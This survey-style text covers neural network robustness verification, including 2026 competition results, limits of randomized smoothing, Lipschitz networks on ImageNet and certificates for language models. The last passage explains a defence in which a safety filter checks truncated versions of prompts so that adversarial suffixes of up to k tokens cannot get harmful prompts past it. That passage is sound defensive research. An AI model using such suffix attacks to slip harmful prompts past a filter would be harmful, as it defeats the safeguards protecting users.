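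In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than the number of variables. Arguments that verification must take exponential time have therefore lost their usual basis. The NP-completeness of verification never depended on the hypothesis and still stands. Froese and colleagues also showed, under a different assumption that the new algorithms don't contradict, that no algorithm can limit the effect of a large input dimension d on running time to a factor that is independent of the network's size.

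OpenAI's algorithm won't make verifiers run any faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Translating a network into a formula can also require many more variables than the network has units, because the formula must encode the arithmetic bit by bit.

All these results concern the worst case, so they don't establish whether hard networks are common or robust to small changes. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) finds that exact verification does not become easy when a network's parameters are randomly perturbed. The simplex method, by contrast, is slow on some contrived problems but fast once their numbers change slightly at random. The finding leaves open how verifiers perform on the networks that people want to certify.

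### What verifiers solved in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verification tools, in which the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 92%.

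| Problems | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 100% |
| 3-SAT formulas | up to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 seconds | 100% |
| Small transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| Convolutional networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80.0% |
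| Convolutional network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 minutes | 100% |

The first row shows progress since the original runs on these aircraft networks, which took from seconds to days, with some never finishing. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within about two minutes each.

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG16 but only 61.5% of those for transformers with about 1/2,000 as many parameters. Some of the VGG16 problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves the on/off state of most units fixed. The transformers also contain non-ReLU operations that are harder to bound tightly. A claim to have "verified a network with 138 million parameters" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also specifies the region of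 inputs covered.

These percentages don't estimate how often verification succeeds in general, because the designers chose the problems to separate good tools from bad ones. For the transformers, they removed images that a basic method could certify or for which an attack found a counterexample.

This selection also makes false proofs hard to detect. The tool ACT received credit for all 200 transformer problems, although no other tool solved more than 123. It finished tenth overall and gave ten incorrect answers on other problem sets. The organisers can reject a claimed proof if another tool finds a valid counterexample, but few of these problems had one. ACT may have solved all 200, but its score is weak evidence of that. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require proofs that another program can check.

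Time limits also affect comparisons between networks. Kaulen contributed problems from six networks with certified training, after running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each one with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 ended without an answer, which is about 35 days of computing. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the results for a standard network and a wider version were:

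| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network may look less robust only because of the time limit. If every image the verifier left undecided were robust, certified accuracy would be 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wider one. At 8/255, where the verifier timed out on only 1.3% of the images for both networks, the wider network had slightly higher ordinary accuracy but slightly lower certified accuracy (34.6% against 35.5%). Fewer images are robust at the larger radius, but the verifier reaches an answer on more images, partly because training for a larger radius produces networks that are easier to bound.

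The computation needed for verification also affects how researchers design networks. Kaulen and colleagues could not run complete verification on every candidate when tuning the settings of certified training, so they guided the search with a faster incomplete method.

### Looseness that grows with depth and width

More computing time doesn't tighten the bounds from a loose method, and those bounds can get much looser as the network gets deeper. Suppose each layer has 100 units and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, with signs chosen so that the layer preserves Euclidean distances. Interval propagation multiplies the half-width of every range by 100 × 0.1 = 10 at each layer, so after five layers the computed half-widths are 100,000 times the original. If we ignore the ReLUs, the five layers together also preserve Euclidean distances, so the true half-widths are at most 10 times the original. The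 computed ranges are therefore at least 10,000 times too wide, and each further layer multiplies that factor by 10. With 400 units per layer and weights of 0.05 or −0.05, interval propagation would multiply the half-widths by 20 at each layer.

Linear relaxation loses much less, but it also has a limit. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that many published methods approximate a single optimisation problem, in which each ReLU is replaced by the tightest convex relaxation that uses only its own summed input. They solved this problem exactly for networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solution did little to close the gap between the lower bounds on robustness from verifiers and the upper bounds from attacks, so better algorithms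 for the same relaxation would not have helped much.

The small network from earlier runs into this barrier. At r = 0.18, the straight line above h2 gave a lower limit of −0.04 on the score, and no other convex description of h2 in terms of its incoming sum does better. But the sum comes from two inputs, and using them separately allows a tighter line:

h2 ≤ (4/9)(x1 − 0.42)

This holds everywhere in the region. At the corner (0.42, 0.38), where the old line gave h2 a value of 0.08, the new one gives the true value, 0. The lower limit on the score becomes 0.04, which is the true minimum, so the input has a certificate without splitting. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) developed relaxations of this kind in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. Other methods constrain several units together, which excludes combinations of values that never occur at the same input.

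The competition results show that verifiers have moved past the barrier. The designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark removed every image that plain CROWN could certify, which left 200 problems. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 127 of them by combining branching with cutting planes, which are extra constraints that link several units. It found counterexamples in 33 and left 40 undecided.

However, these networks were trained using CROWN, so they were easier to bound than most. Verifiers with the same kind of branching could certify almost nothing for the adversarially trained networks in De Palma's experiments and those of Melis and colleagues. The competition's traffic sign problems use networks whose weights are nearly all 1 or −1. On these, the best tool found 36 counterexamples in 45 problems, and no tool proved any image robust.

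### What a radius means for a large image

Randomized smoothing avoids both difficulties because it only needs to run the network on many noisy copies of the input, and the number of copies doesn't depend on the input dimension d. The remaining difficulty is the size of the certified radius.

A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. If they all change by the same amount, the Euclidean length of the change is about 388 times that amount. A certificate with radius 0.5 therefore covers a uniform change of up to 0.5/388 = 0.0013 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is about a third of one grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Image files store whole grey levels, so the certificate doesn't cover a change of one level to every value.

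The radius allows larger changes when fewer values change. Up to 16,256 values, or 11% of the photograph, could change by one grey level each, or a single value could change by 127 levels. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same radius allows a uniform change of 2.3 grey levels, seven times the uniform change it allows on the photograph.

The ℓ∞ norm describes uniform changes more directly, so researchers looked for noise better suited to it. Three papers from 2020 proved limits on what any such noise could achieve. A simple classifier shows why. Suppose it answers A whenever the sum of all the colour values is below some threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value gives the sum a standard deviation of σ√d, while raising every value by ε raises the sum by εd. When d is large the total noise is close to Gaussian, so A loses its majority once

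ε > σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) / √d.

A smoothing certificate uses only the vote shares, so it must hold for any base classifier that could have produced them, including one that depends only on the sum of the input's coordinates. Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help, because the sum of many independent noise values is nearly Gaussian. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved a limit on these certificates for a wide class of noise distributions with independent coordinates, and concluded that Gaussian noise is already about as good as any in that class for the ℓ∞ norm.

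In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of independence and proved that any noise that certifies radius ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation of at least a constant times ε√d in almost every coordinate. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) found a similar limit for any method that relies only on how often the classifier predicts each class under random noise.

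Certifying a photograph at a radius of 8/255, the radius commonly used for CIFAR-10, with 99.9% of the votes would require noise with a standard deviation σ of about 3.9, although colour values only run from 0 to 1. Averaging the noisy picture over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels would reduce the noise to about 0.25, but leave a picture of only 14 by 14 pixels.

Adding pixels doesn't always weaken the guarantee. If we enlarge a 32 by 32 image to 224 by 224 by copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block, a classifier can average over each block and tolerate seven times as much noise. The Euclidean radius is then seven times as large, and the uniform change to every pixel that it covers stays the same. Cohen and colleagues made a similar point about high-resolution photographs. The guarantee per pixel shrinks when the extra pixels carry detail that the classifier needs. The theorems' limits apply only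 to smoothing, and not to Lipschitz networks or exact verifiers, which use more information than vote shares.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

An ordinary classifier performs poorly on the noisy images used in randomized smoothing. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so one can serve as the denoiser. Each noisy copy goes through the denoiser once, then through an unmodified classifier, and the votes determine the certificate as before. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so it covers the denoiser and classifier together.

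The main alternative is a network with a known Lipschitz constant. Earlier networks of this kind had at most about 100 million parameters on ImageNet and fitted the training data poorly. *LipNeXt* reaches two billion parameters by keeping every weight matrix orthogonal throughout training, so each one preserves all distances. Convolutions, which mix neighbouring pixels in most image networks, are harder to control. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image, so LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts. It also avoids attention, the central operation of transformers, because attention has no simple Lipschitz limit.

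The table compares these systems on ImageNet. Ordinary accuracy is each certified system's accuracy on unaltered images, and the last column gives the uniform change that the radius covers.

| System | Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Network runs per certificate | Uniform change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 100,000 | 0.33 |
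| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 0.5 | 71.1% | 82.8% | thousands | 0.33 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 1 | 54.3% | 77.1% | thousands | 0.66 |
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | 1 | 14.2% | 18.8% | 1 | 0.66 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | 1 | 0.66 |
| BRONet, 86 million parameters, with generated images | 36/255 | 40.7% | 52.3% | 1 | 0.09 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% | 1 | 0.09 |

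At radius 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as the best Lipschitz network, LipNeXt. However, it needs thousands of runs of a denoiser and a classifier that together have more than 800 million parameters, and each certificate has a small chance of being false. The comparison also favours smoothing because its classifier was trained on a much larger set of images, while LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet. The classifier is 88.6% accurate without smoothing, and smoothing lowers its ordinary accuracy by about 6 points at radius 0.5 and 12 at radius 1.

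Larger models have helped mostly at small radii, because a larger denoiser and classifier can't restore detail that the noise has destroyed. At radius 0.5, the diffusion system's certified accuracy is 22 points higher than the original smoothed network's. At radius 3, it is 13.1%, only about one point higher.

The Lipschitz results show a similar pattern. Going from one billion to two billion parameters raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy by 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 at radius 1. Between those two radii, a factor of seven, certified accuracy falls by about 19 points and ordinary accuracy by 16. (LipNeXt used a separately trained network for each.)

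Hu and colleagues report a 3% gain in certified accuracy over earlier work at a radius of 36/255. That figure is right for networks trained without generated images, but BRONet trained with them comes within half a point of LipNeXt's certified accuracy with about a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt has a larger lead in ordinary accuracy, of 4.7 points.

In a separate experiment on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels multiplied its parameters by 16 and raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. This is about 1.8 points per doubling of parameters, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth helped less. At a width of 2,048 channels, certified accuracy was 26.2% with 32 layers, 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128.

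On CIFAR-10, enlarging a network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images added, a network of 512 million parameters did better at both radii, reaching 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 92.7%.

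### Certificates for language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a word cannot be changed by a small amount such as 0.01. A robustness certificate therefore requires a definition of which texts count as nearby.

One choice is to include every text that differs from the prompt in a few tokens. Because this set is finite, a program could in principle check every text in it. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, replacing any one token gives about 5 million alternatives, which is feasible to check for a small model. Replacing any two gives about 12.5 trillion. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. A verifier that can only run the model, and can't use its structure, must try them all in the worst case.

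Another choice is to work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The methods for images then apply in principle. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies language models with zonotopes, shapes like boxes with slanted sides that can record how coordinates vary together. It notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness.

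*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests models as large as GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to see whether the predicted next token stays the same throughout a region around the input. The method estimates how far the outputs can move and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, it certified 40% of 50 GPT-2 inputs at a radius of 0.002. A factor of 1.5 raised this to 54%, but sampling and attacks showed that some of those certificates were false. With a factor of 2, no known failures remained among 150 inputs to GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is evidence that the method is usually right, but it isn't a proof, so these aren't certificates in the sense used for images. The figures also count predictions that stay the same, whether or not they are correct.

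The radius is a bigger problem. The numbers in GPT-2's embeddings are typically around 0.1 in size, so a region of radius 0.002 around one token probably contains no other token. If so, even a sound certificate of this size would cover no alternative text.

Lipschitz networks might give larger certified regions, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that they are poorly suited to language. Their Lipschitz bounds loosen from layer to layer and prevent attention from switching sharply between tokens, which a model may need to do to follow exact rules.

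The sentence problems in VNN-COMP use regions that reflect meaning more closely. For each sentence in two datasets, one of medical questions and one of people asking whether they are talking to a robot, the designers generated variants with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases. They embedded each variant with an existing language model, reduced the embedding to 30 numbers, and used the smallest box containing all the sentence's variants as the region. The verified network is a small classifier with 128 hidden units. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems within the limit of 20 seconds each, but it proved robustness in only 418. In the other 662, it found a point in the box that the classifier misclassified, even though the designers had trained the classifier against attacks in these boxes.

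Neither answer applies directly to text, because a counterexample in the box may not be the embedding of any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the embeddings.

Certificates for large language models are easier to obtain if the permitted change is narrow. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who appends up to k tokens to a harmful prompt to get it past a safety filter. Their program removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to k. It runs the filter on the full text and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags that prompt by itself, no suffix of up to k tokens can get it through.

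For k = 20 this takes 21 runs of the filter, which can be a model of any size, instead of one run for each of about 10^94 possible suffixes. Certified accuracy on harmful prompts is at least as high as the filter's ordinary accuracy on them. The program loses accuracy on harmless prompts, because it rejects them if the filter wrongly flags any of the 21 versions. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the program has to try every combination of removed tokens, which takes more than 160,000 runs for three insertions in a text of 100 tokens.
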